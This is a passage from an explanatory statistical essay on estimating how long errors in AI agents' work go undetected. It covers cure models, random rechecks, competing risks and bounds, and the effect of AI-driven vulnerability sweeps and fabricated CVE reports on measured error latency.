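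Clinical trials show how much the choice of curve can matter beyond that age. Vadgama, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Survival for Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Therapy*, fitted many models to the first data from a trial of 101 lymphoma patients, all followed for at least 12 months, and checked the predictions at month 48. The errors ranged from an overestimate of 8.3% to an underestimate of 33.5%. Cure models did best, and doctors had a medical reason to expect some long-term survivors, but these models disagreed about the size of the cured group until more data came in. Estimates can still differ after longer follow-up. Green, Kurt and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets*, report that in a melanoma trial with at least five years of follow-up, estimates of the share of long-term survivors on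 one drug ranged from 16% to 26%, depending on the distribution.

Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom proposed a correction for short follow-up in *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018). Their method compares how far the survival curve falls over the last two stretches of follow-up and assumes that later falls will keep shrinking in the same proportion, much as an actuary extends a claims triangle with a tail factor. Ibi and Omori tested this method and their own variant on simulated patients, 20% of whom were cured, in *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up* (2026).

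| Uncured patients still without the event at the end | Uncorrected estimate of the cured share | Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom | Ibi and Omori |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21.5% | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| 22% | 37.9% | 34.2% | 36.2% |

The corrections worked well when the follow-up was almost long enough, but removed only a small part of the error when it was much too short. A recently started record of agents' work is probably closer to the second case.

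### Why the never-found share cancels out

A list of found errors contains even less information about the never-found share. If the cure model describes errors instead of changes, π is simply q, the share of errors that nobody will ever find. Let F₀(t) be the proportion of the findable errors that people have found by age t, and f₀(t) its density. Then, among all errors,

F(t) = (1 − q)F₀(t) and f(t) = (1 − q)f₀(t)

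The likelihood for right-truncated data divides f(t) by F(T), where T is the time from the error's origin to the date of analysis:

f(t)/F(T) = (1 − q)f₀(t) / ((1 − q)F₀(T)) = f₀(t)/F₀(T)

The factor (1 − q) cancels for every error on the list, whatever its age, so the list would look the same whether it came from 1,000 errors that people will all eventually find or from 10,000 of which they will find a tenth. More data would make the estimate of F₀ more precise but would not help estimate q. Seaman and colleagues explain that the estimated distribution describes only those who will eventually have the event. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* defines its population the same way, as patients who will have the reaction before they die.

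Knowing the volume of work doesn't identify q either, because the number of errors found per change depends on p and q only through the product p(1 − q). To estimate p and q separately, an analyst needs evidence about errors that doesn't depend on someone happening to notice them.

### Rechecking a random sample

Suppose agents have completed 20,000 work items, and people have found errors in 400 of them. The team draws 500 of the other 19,600 at random and has a reviewer examine each one thoroughly. The reviewer finds six errors and normally catches 80% of the errors in the items examined. If each faulty item has one error, the estimated number of hidden errors is

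19,600 × (6/500) / 0.8 = 294

The agents have therefore made about 694 errors, and people had found 58% of them before the recheck. Because the estimate is based on only six errors, the 95% interval is wide, from about 110 to 640 hidden errors, which means people had found between 38% and 78% of all errors. Rechecking 2,000 items and finding 24 errors would narrow the interval to about 190 to 440. If a recheck of 500 items found no errors, there could still be nearly 150 hidden ones.

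The sample has to be random. If the reviewer picks items that look suspicious, the estimate will probably be too high, and if busy staff offer their simplest items, it will be too low. The team can recheck a larger share of the risky work if it records each item's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

False alarms matter too, because errors are rare in unflagged work. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 1% of sound items would report about five errors in 500 items that contained none. A second person therefore needs to confirm each of the six.

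People would have found some of the 294 hidden errors the following week, so not all of them are never-found errors. Rechecking old work gives a better idea of the never-found share. Suppose, for every 1,000 changes made two years ago, people have found 30 errors and a recheck implies that another 20 are still hidden. Any never-found errors are among those 20, so they make up at most 40% of the 50 errors. If people later find five of the 20, the limit falls to 30%. The limit has a margin of error, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about the tail.

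When a recheck finds an error, nobody can learn when a user would have noticed it. The analyst should therefore treat that error as right-censored on the day of the recheck. Counting it as an ordinary discovery would make users seem to find errors sooner than they do.

### Errors that the recheck also misses

The team needs to estimate the reviewer's 80% catch rate. It could mix 50 items with known errors into the reviewer's pile without saying which they are. If the reviewer catches 40, the estimate is 80%, with an interval from about 66% to 90%. That range alone would put the 294 figure anywhere between about 260 and 355, which is less uncertainty than comes from having only six errors.

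The larger problem is that hidden errors are probably harder to spot than the 50 known ones, which somebody has already noticed. If the reviewer catches 80% of the known errors but only 40% of the hidden ones, the estimate should be 588 instead of 294, and nothing in the recheck would show the difference.

Having two people examine the same sample independently can help estimate how many errors it contains, including those neither person found. If each finds six errors and four are the same, each has found four of the other's six, which suggests that each catches two-thirds of the errors. The estimated total in the sample is 6 × 6/4, or nine. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many of the next catch have marks.

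The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose the sample contains 18 errors, and nine of them follow from a mistake in the specification both reviewers are using, so neither can recognise those nine. Each finds six of the other nine, including four that both find, and the estimate is again nine, half the true number. A third reviewer with the same specification would not change this. The problem is probably worst when the model that did the work also reviews it, since it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

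Checks of different kinds are more useful than repeated checks of one kind. For the shop's sales tax, one reviewer could read the code while another recalculated a sample of invoices by hand from the tax rules. The recalculation would catch a mistake in the specification. But if both reviewers misunderstood a tax rule in the same way, neither would catch the resulting error. Apart from sampling error, even a careful recheck therefore gives only a lower limit on the number of hidden errors.

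## What if the work is replaced or abandoned before its errors are found?

Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's tax module in September, two months before the customer abroad would have noticed the wrong invoice. If the new code rounds correctly, error A is gone and the customer never complains. Nobody learns that the error existed or refunds the customers it had already overcharged.

Statisticians call the rewrite a competing event because it ends the chance of discovery. If the analyst only loses access to the shop's records in September (loss to follow-up), error A is still in the code and a customer can still find it in November, so the analyst can treat the error as right-censored.

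| What happens | Can someone still discover the error? | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the faulty code | Rarely, from old output such as invoices | Competing event |
| Someone rewrites the code and unknowingly removes the fault | Rarely | Competing event |
| Someone rewrites the code and copies the fault | Yes | Keep following, with the original date |
| Someone notices the fault and repairs it without reporting it | Someone already has | Discovery, though the record may show only a rewrite |
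| Everyone stops using the project | Hardly | Competing event |
| The developers leave, but people still use the software | Yes | Right-censored when the records end |
| The team stops checking old work | Yes, but more slowly | Keep following |

When nobody records a repair, it is hard to tell whether it was deliberate or accidental. *Was self-admitted technical debt removal a real removal* examines comments in which developers on five Java projects admitted that code was not yet right. Between 20% and 50% of these comments disappeared by accident when someone deleted a whole class or method. Developers mentioned only 8% of the removals in commit messages.

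In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) recorded the first thing that happened to each of about two million lines in 120 TypeScript projects. Developers removed 25.6% of the lines along with their file or in a large edit, deleted 8.2% in small edits, rewrote 17.3% and reformatted 2.6%. The other 46.3% had not changed. Gurov also reviewed 22 studies of how long pieces of code last, 20 of which treated every kind of ending as the same event.

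### How replacement shortens measured latency

Suppose people discover each hidden error at a rate of 0.03 a month and delete the faulty code at a rate of 0.06 a month, whatever the age of the error. One or the other then happens at a rate of 0.09 a month. A third of these events are discoveries, so people discover only a third of the errors. Those errors have a mean latency of 1/0.09, or about 11 months. If nobody deleted any code, people would eventually discover every error, after about 33 months on average.

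The next table keeps the discovery hazard at 0.03 and changes only the deletion hazard.

| Deletion hazard per month | Errors ever discovered | Mean latency of discovered errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33.3 months |
| 0.03 | 50% | 16.7 months |
| 0.06 | 33% | 11.1 months |
| 0.12 | 20% | 6.7 months |

If a team starts replacing its code twice as fast, its mean latency will eventually fall from 11.1 to 6.7 months, even though its checking is no better. Errors do spend less time in the code, which is a benefit. But the team finds only a fifth of them instead of a third, so it can repair less of the damage they did.

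Growth in the volume of work shortens the average further. If volume doubles every six months, the growth rate of 0.1155 per month adds to the two hazards, and the average for found errors is 1/(0.03 + 0.06 + 0.1155), or 4.9 months. Long after growth stops, the average is still only 11.1 months, because the errors in deleted code are never found.

### What share of errors will people discover?

The cause-specific hazard of discovery, h₁(t), is the rate at which people discover errors among those still hidden in the code at age t. Deletion has its own hazard, h₂(t). The probability that neither has happened by age t is

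S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du)

The cumulative incidence of discovery is the share of all errors that people have discovered by age t:

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h₁(u)S(u) du

In the example with hazards of 0.03 and 0.06, it is 22% at one year and levels off at 33%.

The Aalen–Johansen estimator calculates cumulative incidence from a record of errors followed over time. At each discovery, it multiplies the estimated share of errors still in place by the proportion discovered at that moment and adds the product to a running total. *Improving precision of vaccine efficacy evaluation using immune correlate data* uses the same sum for infections in vaccine trials.

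Suppose an analyst plants ten harmless errors in the shop's code and watches them for a year. In month 4 the shop hands one module to a supplier, and the analyst can no longer follow the error in it.

| Month | Event | Errors under observation | S just before | Added to share discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Discovery | 10 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 3 | Deletion | 9 | 0.900 | |
| 4 | Loss of follow-up | 8 | 0.800 | |
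| 5 | Discovery | 7 | 0.800 | 0.114 |
| 6 | Deletion | 6 | 0.686 | |
| 8 | Deletion | 5 | 0.571 | |
| 10 | Discovery | 4 | 0.457 | 0.114 |

An estimated 33% of the errors are discovered within the year. A Kaplan–Meier curve that treats the three deletions as censored gives 42%. This is an estimate of the share that would have been discovered if nobody had deleted any code, and it is right only if the deleted errors were as easy to notice as the rest.

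### Two regressions for two questions

A manager might want to know whether one team notices errors faster than another, or whether it eventually finds more of them. For the first question, the manager can use a Cox model that censors each error at deletion, because it compares cause-specific hazards. For the second, the manager can use Fine–Gray regression, introduced in 1999, which models the subdistribution hazard. This is the rate of discovery among all undiscovered errors, including those in deleted code.

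Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, acknowledge that keeping cases at risk after a competing event strikes many people as unnatural. They relate the cause-specific and subdistribution hazards through a reduction factor, the proportion of the Fine–Gray risk set that has not had a competing event. If the monthly hazards are 0.03 for discovery and 0.06 for removal, 78% of errors are undiscovered after a year, but only 34% are both undiscovered and still in the code. The reduction factor at one year is therefore 0.34/0.78, or 0.44, and the subdistribution hazard is 0.03 × 0.44, or 0.013 a month.

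Suppose two teams both find errors at a rate of 0.03 a month, but the first deletes code at a rate of 0.06 a month and the second at 0.12. The ratio of the second team's cause-specific hazard of discovery to the first's is 1 at every age. The ratio of their subdistribution hazards, which the Fine–Gray model uses, starts at 1 and falls to 0.46 after a year. By then the second team has found 17% of its errors and the first 22%, because the second deleted more of its errors before finding them. Both ratios are correct, but an analyst who used the Fine–Gray ratio to measure how carefully the teams check would wrongly conclude that the second team was less careful.

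Gurov made a similar mistake. Gurov meant to study what makes developers remove lines that still exist, but the program counted rewritten lines as at risk of removal for another 1,081 days on average. This affected a fifth of the sample. Import and export statements more than a year old seemed to have half the usual risk of removal, but this effect was no longer significant after the correction. Gurov found the mistake only by checking the database query against the definition in the paper.

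The choice of model probably matters less when overall rates of change are similar, as they were for agents' and people's lines in Xia and Miller's comparison. Rahman and colleagues report fitting both kinds of model.

### Deleted code may contain different errors

The simplest way to estimate what latency would be without deletion is to treat deletion as censoring. This assumes that errors in deleted code would otherwise have been found at the same rate as other errors of the same age. If that assumption is false, the censoring is informative.

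Errors in code that is replaced or deleted may be easier or harder to notice than average. Developers often read and rewrite busy files, so errors in the code they replace may be easier to notice. But a team may delete a feature because nobody uses it, and nobody would have noticed its errors.

Suppose half of all errors are in busy files, where the discovery hazard is 0.05 a month and the deletion hazard is 0.10. The other half are in quiet files, where the hazards are 0.01 and 0.02. Without deletion, people would discover 46% of the errors within two years. A single Kaplan–Meier curve that censors deletions gives 36%, because a growing share of the remaining errors are in quiet files.

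Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, calculated the bias in the Kaplan–Meier estimate for five equal groups of patients with different death rates. At a point where true survival was 20%, the estimate was 31% when the groups with the highest death rates had the most censoring, and 9% when they had the least. Censoring removed about two-thirds of the patients in both cases. Slud and Rubinstein found large errors only when censoring was this heavy and strongly linked to death rates.

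Code can certainly meet the first condition, but it is less clear whether it meets the second. In Gurov's data, 45% of the deleted lines were deleted when someone removed a whole file, and models with up to 196 features could barely predict which lines within a project developers would remove. This suggests that removal often has little to do with the particular line, and perhaps with how noticeable its errors are. Small edits were much easier to predict, so they are more likely to be informative.

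### Can the data reveal the dependence?

The data can't reveal whether deletion is informative, because the analyst sees only what happened first. Take again the errors with hazards of 0.03 and 0.06. Three different explanations would produce exactly the same record:

- Deletion has nothing to do with how noticeable an error is. Without deletion, people would discover 30% of the errors within a year and all of them eventually.
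- Teams delete only code whose errors nobody would ever have noticed. Without deletion, people would discover 22% within a year and never more than a third.
- Teams always happen to delete code just before someone would have noticed its error. Without deletion, people would discover 66% within a year.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved in general that for any observed pattern of competing events, there is a model with independent waiting times that reproduces it exactly. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the events are independent. In Tsiatis's example of two diseases, one set of values implies that 37% of animals would live to age 10 if only the first disease existed. The standard calculation, which assumes independence, gives 14%. Observing more animals would not show which figure is right, because Tsiatis already assumed that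 the observed probabilities were known exactly.

*The identifiability of the competing risks model (1989)* gives conditions under which data on characteristics such as a file's age or size can overcome the problem. But these conditions apply within particular models of how the characteristics affect each waiting time, so the analyst still has to assume a model that the discoveries and deletions alone can't confirm.

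### Peterson's bounds

An analyst who doesn't want to assume anything about the dependence can still set limits. In 1976 Peterson showed that the share of errors people would discover by age t without deletion, F(t), must satisfy

(share discovered by t) ≤ F(t) ≤ (share discovered or deleted by t)

If people notice errors at a hazard of 0.03 per month and delete unnoticed ones at 0.06 per month, the share that would have been noticed within a year without deletion is between 22% and 66%. The lower limit assumes that nobody would have noticed any of the deleted errors by then, and the upper limit assumes that somebody would have noticed all of them. The 44-point gap is the share of errors that people deleted during the year before anyone noticed them.

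*Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) explains that the observed data alone cannot give narrower bounds. The paper combines the bounds for people with different characteristics to bound the effect of each characteristic, but it must assume a form for that effect.

Such limits can be more useful for comparisons than for absolute levels. *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer* estimates changes in American mortality since 1970 without assuming that cancer and cardiovascular disease are independent. Its bounds are fairly tight and show much more progress against cancer than earlier estimates did. Time until death from cancer rose by about 10% for white men and 20% for white women.

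Slud and Rubinstein narrowed Peterson's bounds by limiting how much the censored cases could differ from the rest. For errors in code, let ρ be the rate at which people would have discovered errors in deleted code, divided by the rate for errors of the same age in code that remains. If ρ is 1, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is right. Peterson's bounds correspond to ρ being zero and ρ being infinite.

| Age | Lower bound | ρ = ½ | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | Upper bound |
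|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 15% | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| 12 months | 22% | 26% | 30% | 37% | 66% |
| 24 months | 29% | 42% | 51% | 64% | 88% |

If the analyst assumes ρ is between ½ and 2, the range at one year shrinks from 44 points to about 10. Slud and Rubinstein applied this to 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of cardiovascular causes, treating heart attacks as the event and deaths from stroke or a blocked lung artery as censoring. At 51 months, Peterson's bounds on survival were 17% and 43%, and assuming ρ was between ½ and 2 narrowed them to 26% and 36%.

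### Weighting and copulas

Inverse-probability weighting is meant to remove the dependence by using what the analyst knows about each item. In the example of busy and quiet files, only 30% of busy code survives a year, compared with 79% of quiet code. An error discovered at that age therefore counts as 1/0.30, or 3.3 errors, in a busy file and as 1/0.79, or 1.3 errors, in a quiet one. The extra weight accounts for similar errors that people deleted before anyone noticed them. With correct weights, the estimate at two years would be 46% instead of 36%.

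The method assumes that, among files with the same recorded characteristics, deletion is unrelated to how noticeable the errors are. An analyst can record how often people edit a file, but may not know whether anyone uses the feature it supports. The method also requires some code of every kind to survive, and a few survivors with very large weights make the estimate erratic. For the prostate cancer patients, Slud and Rubinstein adjusted for eight characteristics using a regression model that relies on the same independence assumption. The result stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the Kaplan–Meier curve, which is reassuring only if those characteristics account for the dependence.

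A copula can be used to test how much the remaining dependence between discovery and deletion could matter. It is a function that joins the separate distributions of the two times with a chosen strength of association. The copula-graphic estimator extends Kaplan–Meier to this case. *Generalized copula-graphic estimator* (de Uña-Álvarez and Veraverbeke, 2012) uses the copula only for the competing event and treats the end of the study as ordinary independent censoring. This suits a follow-up file because the date an analyst pulls the data is unrelated to any particular error.

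Kendall's tau is a common measure of the strength of association. It is 0 for unrelated times and 1 when the times always rank in the same order. With hazards of 0.03 and 0.06 and a Clayton copula, a common type, the share of errors that would be discovered within a year if nothing were deleted is 30% for a tau of 0, 36% for 0.25 and 47% for 0.5. The share also depends on the type of copula. At two years and a tau of 0.5, it is 80% with the Clayton and 71% with the Gumbel, another common type.

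Some methods estimate the association instead of assuming it. *Dependent censoring based on copulas (2021)* shows that this is possible if the analyst assumes a family of curves for each of the two times. *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models* (Delhelle and Van Keilegom, 2024) extends this to events that may never happen, which would include errors that nobody ever notices. However, *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference (2026)* cites a warning that the likelihood may contain little information about the true association. Reporting results for a range of values is probably safer than relying on one estimate.

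Engineers may find it easier to judge a length of time than a value of tau. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis (2025)* uses doctors' estimates of the longest patients could be expected to survive after leaving a study. If engineers judged that errors in deleted code would have stayed hidden for at most another 24 months on average, the mean latency without deletion would be between 11 and 27 months (11 + ⅔ × 24).

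### What happened to 464,900 problems in AI-written code?

*Debt Behind the AI Boom*, the study of commits by AI assistants, is the largest test of how long problems last in AI-written code. Liu and colleagues tracked 464,900 problems to the latest version of each project and found that 105,364 (22.7%) were still there. They also grouped the problems by age.

| Time since the AI commit | Problems tracked | Still present | Share |
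|---|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| All | 464,900 | 105,364 | 22.7% |

Just over a fifth of the newest problems were still present, as were over a fifth of the oldest. If problems of every age had faced the same hazards, that share would have fallen with age. Perhaps most problems disappear within weeks and the rest last a long time. The age groups may also differ because a few large projects could dominate any of them. Liu and colleagues also collected commits from all branches of each project, including side versions that developers may never have merged. A problem on an abandoned branch would never appear in the latest version, so it would count as resolved.

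They also count a problem as resolved if someone has deleted or completely rewritten the file, which they say may slightly understate how long problems persist. This hardly affects the 22.7% figure as a measure of what is still in the code, because a problem in a deleted file is gone.

Developers may have fixed some of the other 77.3% deliberately, and studies of earlier code suggest how many. *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings* (Li and Yang, 2022) examined warnings from automatic checkers in four Java projects. Of 1,278 warnings that had really disappeared, developers had fixed 138, or 11%. The rest had disappeared for other reasons, such as deletion of the code. In *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools* (2022), two researchers judged that 660 of 1,357 warnings that had disappeared, or 49%, were worth acting on and had been fixed. That sample left out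 warnings that disappeared along with their whole file, which may explain part of the difference.

If developers deliberately fixed between 11% and 49% of the problems that vanished from AI-written code, they fixed between 8% and 38% of all the problems tracked. The other vanished problems could have been easy or hard to notice, so by Peterson's reasoning, if nobody had deleted or rewritten code for other reasons, developers would have fixed somewhere between 8% and 77% of all tracked problems by now. With the higher fix rate, the range is 38% to 77%.

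Tracking mistakes add to the uncertainty. Li and Yang found that 728 of the 2,006 warnings that a leading tracking method marked as removed were still there. Liu and colleagues checked 99 of their cases by hand, and their reported accuracy implies that the program missed 9 of the 48 problems that remained and wrongly marked 6 of the 51 that had gone as still present. If those error rates held for the whole dataset, the true share still present would be about 16%, rather than the 22.7% the program marked. But the program had marked 45 of the 99 as still present, twice the overall rate, so the checked cases may not be typical.

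Most of the problems are also minor. About 89% are code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but which users would seldom notice. Only 6% are correctness problems, such as the undefined name that Devin introduced in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl. A maintainer fixed that one after 42 days. A curve for correctness problems alone would be more relevant to how long errors go undetected.

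Researchers could learn much more by classifying a random sample of the 359,536 vanished problems as deliberate fixes, deletions or incidental rewrites. With the dates of those changes and of the problems that remain, they could use the Aalen–Johansen estimator to estimate what share of problems developers had fixed by each age. A sample of 1,000 would give the overall share of fixes to within about three percentage points if every case were clear. Many would be unclear, since the two researchers who judged the 1,357 Java warnings could not tell why 38% of them had disappeared.

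## What happens when error-finding itself improves?

When people get better at finding errors, the average latency of the errors they find can rise for years before it falls. A new scanning tool examines old work as well as new, so it finds errors that have been hidden for a decade, which raise the average. Statisticians call a change like this a calendar effect, because it starts on a particular date and affects errors of every age. Most of the methods in earlier sections assume there are no calendar effects, so that an error of a given age is as likely to be found in one month as in another.

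### Clearing half the backlog

Suppose a team introduces 100 errors every month. Ninety are easy to find and take one month on average, while the other ten are hard and take 100 months on average. Each kind has a constant hazard. If the team has worked like this for long enough, the average latency of the errors it finds is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9 months.

Most hidden errors are hard ones, unlike most of the errors found each month. At any time, about 90 easy errors (one month's worth) and 1,000 hard ones (100 months' worth) are hidden, and their average age is about 92 months. If the team runs a new tool over all its old work and finds half of the hidden errors, 545 errors with an average latency of 92 months enter the record together. With the usual 100 discoveries included, the average latency recorded that month is 79 months.

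The effect of better error-finding depends on whether the improvement lasts. The table compares a single sweep with a permanent doubling of every error's detection hazard.

| Time since the change | Average latency of new discoveries, single sweep | Average latency of new discoveries, hazard doubled for good |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.9 months | 10.9 months |
| 3 months | 6.3 months | 18.1 months |
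| 1 year | 6.2 months | 16.9 months |
| 5 years | 6.7 months | 11.4 months |
| Eventually | 10.9 months | 5.5 months |

After the single sweep, the team is no better at finding errors than before, but its average stays about 40% lower for years because half of the old errors that would have turned up later are gone. The permanent improvement halves the time that new errors stay hidden, but the average for new discoveries stays above its old level for about five and a half years. A similar effect may partly explain why the kernel bugs fixed in 2025 were so old.

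The standard correction for right truncation can fail completely after a sweep. Suppose a team has two years of records, a steady volume of work, and errors with a constant hazard and a true mean latency of 24 months. On the last day, the team uses a new tool to find half of its hidden errors. Each of these has a latency t equal to T, the longest it could have had. Under an exponential distribution, the latencies of errors on the list should average less than half of the average T, however long the true mean is. Here they average 64% of it, so the likelihood keeps rising as the assumed mean gets longer, and the best estimate is infinite. The correction works as usual if the analyst ends the data on the day before the sweep.

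### Old flaws found in 2026

Something like this sweep began in 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using a new AI model from Anthropic to look for security flaws in widely used software. The model ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and then separate agents each searched one file, starting with the most likely. Many of the flaws they found were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

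Another was in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers had tested heavily with fuzzers. Carlini and colleagues give its age as 16 years, counting from 2010, when developers reorganised the code in a way that made the fault exploitable. The fault itself dates from 2003, so its latency is about 23 years if counted from its origin, as with the shop's rounding error.

These are chosen examples, and the larger counts don't include how old each flaw was. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and 97 of the flaws had a patch (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and developers had patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic says this human review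 is what limits the pace, so the growth in reports partly reflects how many reviewers it hired.

Few of these flaws have reached the public databases. The 5,087 reports had led to 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, with some flaws appearing in both. According to Anthropic's update on the project, finders usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. A study of CVE ages that ended in autumn 2026 would therefore miss most of the flaws found in the sweep.

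The data-transfer program curl has much better records, because its developers trace every vulnerability to the release that introduced it. curl's *Project status dashboard* shows nine vulnerabilities published in 2025. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 for that year, according to its lead developer, Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The previous annual high was 24 in 2016, which *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), a post on Stenberg's blog, attributes partly to a security audit that year.

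Many of the vulnerabilities now being found in curl are old. Stenberg (bagder, 2026) reported that four of the eight published in April had been in the code for more than 20 years. AISLE, a company with an automated system for finding flaws, later reported one that first shipped in March 2001. The number of known vulnerabilities in past releases has also grown. In July 2025 Stenberg knew of 87 in a release from the end of 2013. By June 2026 the count for version 7.34.0, apparently the same release, was 101 (daniel.haxx.se, *A curl mountain movie*, 2026).

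In *Approaching zero bugs?* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), Stenberg proposed using the age of newly found flaws to judge whether a project is running out of them. If tools could find nearly everything, only recent flaws would be left, and the age should fall towards zero. Stenberg saw no fall yet and concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs. He may be right, but the invented example shows that the age can rise for years while a backlog shrinks, so the lack of a fall is weak evidence.

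Stenberg's graph would also be slow to show a drop. It averages over all vulnerabilities since 2000, and the mean in January 2026 was 7.85 years. If all 12 vulnerabilities published from then until the end of April had been brand new, the mean would have dropped only to 7.35. In May Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026*, gave a mean of eight years and a median of seven, and called the trend stable. An average for each year's discoveries would respond faster.

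Official totals for all software have also risen, but they are weaker evidence of the cause. SecurityWeek quotes figures from the US standards agency NIST, whose National Vulnerability Database adds details to CVE records. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. That quarter ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though other AI tools were already in use. Part of the rise since 2020 comes from changes in who issues CVE numbers, such as the Linux kernel project's decision to assign its own from 2024. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found more CVEs than forecast from January to April and attributed nearly all of the excess to two organisations scaling up, not to less secure software.

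The rise has also reduced what analysts can learn from each record. NIST used to try to analyse every CVE, but in April 2026 it announced that it would focus on those posing the most risk. For the rest, anyone measuring latency may have to work out the affected versions themselves.

### Reports of errors that don't exist

Some of the flaws reported in 2026 were invented. In July a new GitHub account published a batch of advisories, many about the database software SQLite. Berger (2026) checked them for the security company JFrog in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* and concluded that 54 of the account's 55 advisories were fabricated, probably by a language model. One advisory cited lines 3,555 and 3,575 of a file that had 2,706 lines. The National Vulnerability Database had nonetheless rated some of the advisories critical.

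MITRE, which maintains the CVE list, rejected the batch on 31 July, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). Coopersmith points out that MITRE and most other organisations that assign CVE numbers for software they don't produce have to trust whoever submits a report. A contributor to the SQLite User Forum (2026) complained that getting a false record removed takes far more proof than getting one accepted.

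False reports can distort latencies as well as counts. Several of the invented flaws were said to be in SQLite 3.41.0, which came out in February 2023. An analyst who believed those reports would have recorded errors hidden for over three years.

Reports from a careful search need checking too. In November Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the fix proposed in the last report would have created the flaw the report described. A study of vulnerabilities should therefore count five of the 45, and a study of errors should count 41. The team had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which is a calendar effect.

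According to Anthropic's dashboard, reviewers judged 94.2% of the flaws they examined to be valid, close to the rate at curl (41 of 45). But the dashboard's "valid" category includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. An analyst has to remove the duplicates and decide whether the flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix belong in the study.

Stenberg also noticed that AI tools tend to find bugs that no user has run into. Some of these would probably never have been found without the tools. A sweep can therefore turn never-found errors into found errors with long latencies, which raises the average latency further. It also means that an estimate of the never-found share holds only for the tools in use at the time.

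### Are errors getting harder to find, or tools getting better?

A sudden sweep is easy to spot, because errors of every age turn up within a few weeks. In a claims triangle they all lie on one diagonal. A gradual improvement is much harder to separate from other trends. The hazard can depend on an error's age, on when someone made it and on the calendar date. Statisticians call these age, cohort and period effects, and the three dates are tied together:

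origin date + age = calendar date

When someone finds the error, its age is its latency. Suppose the logarithm of the hazard has a linear trend in each of the three. For an error made on date *o* that has reached age *u*,

log h = constant + a*u* + b*o* + c(*o* + *u*) = constant + (a + c)*u* + (b + c)*o*

The data can show a + c and b + c, but not a, b and c separately, even if the record is perfect and includes every hidden error.

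Suppose an analyst tracks the errors made in each month and finds that their hazard of detection falls by about 2% with each month of age. The analyst also finds that, at any given age, the hazard is about 3% higher for errors made one month later. All three explanations in this table fit both patterns.

| Explanation | Effect of each month of age | Effect of each month later the error was made | Effect of each calendar month |
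|---|---|---|---|
| New errors are easier to notice | −2% | +3% | none |
| Tools are improving | −5% | none | +3% |
| Tools are improving, but new errors are harder to notice | −7% | −2% | +5% |

Under the third explanation, agents' errors are becoming harder to notice, and better tools are hiding the trend. A team would want to know this, because errors would start to go undetected for longer if the tools stopped improving. But the discovery dates are exactly the same as under the first explanation. To choose between the two explanations, the analyst has to either assume a value for one of the trends (for example, that new errors are no harder to notice than old ones) or measure it in some other way.

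One way to measure the effect of better tools is to run old and new ones on the same code. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Two earlier Claude models each caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Each model ran on the same code, so the difference comes from the models, not from the code's age or origin. But crashes in a test are only a rough guide to how much faster people will find hidden errors in practice.

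### Measuring time by search effort

The daily weights in the Dutch insurance model are a way of handling calendar effects. Crevecoeur and colleagues call each weight the day's observation exposure and treat it as the length of the day, so a public holiday is very short. They add up these lengths to get each accident's delay, and then fit a single distribution F to all the delays. The probability that a customer reports an accident on a given day is

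F(exposure up to the end of that day) − F(exposure up to its start)

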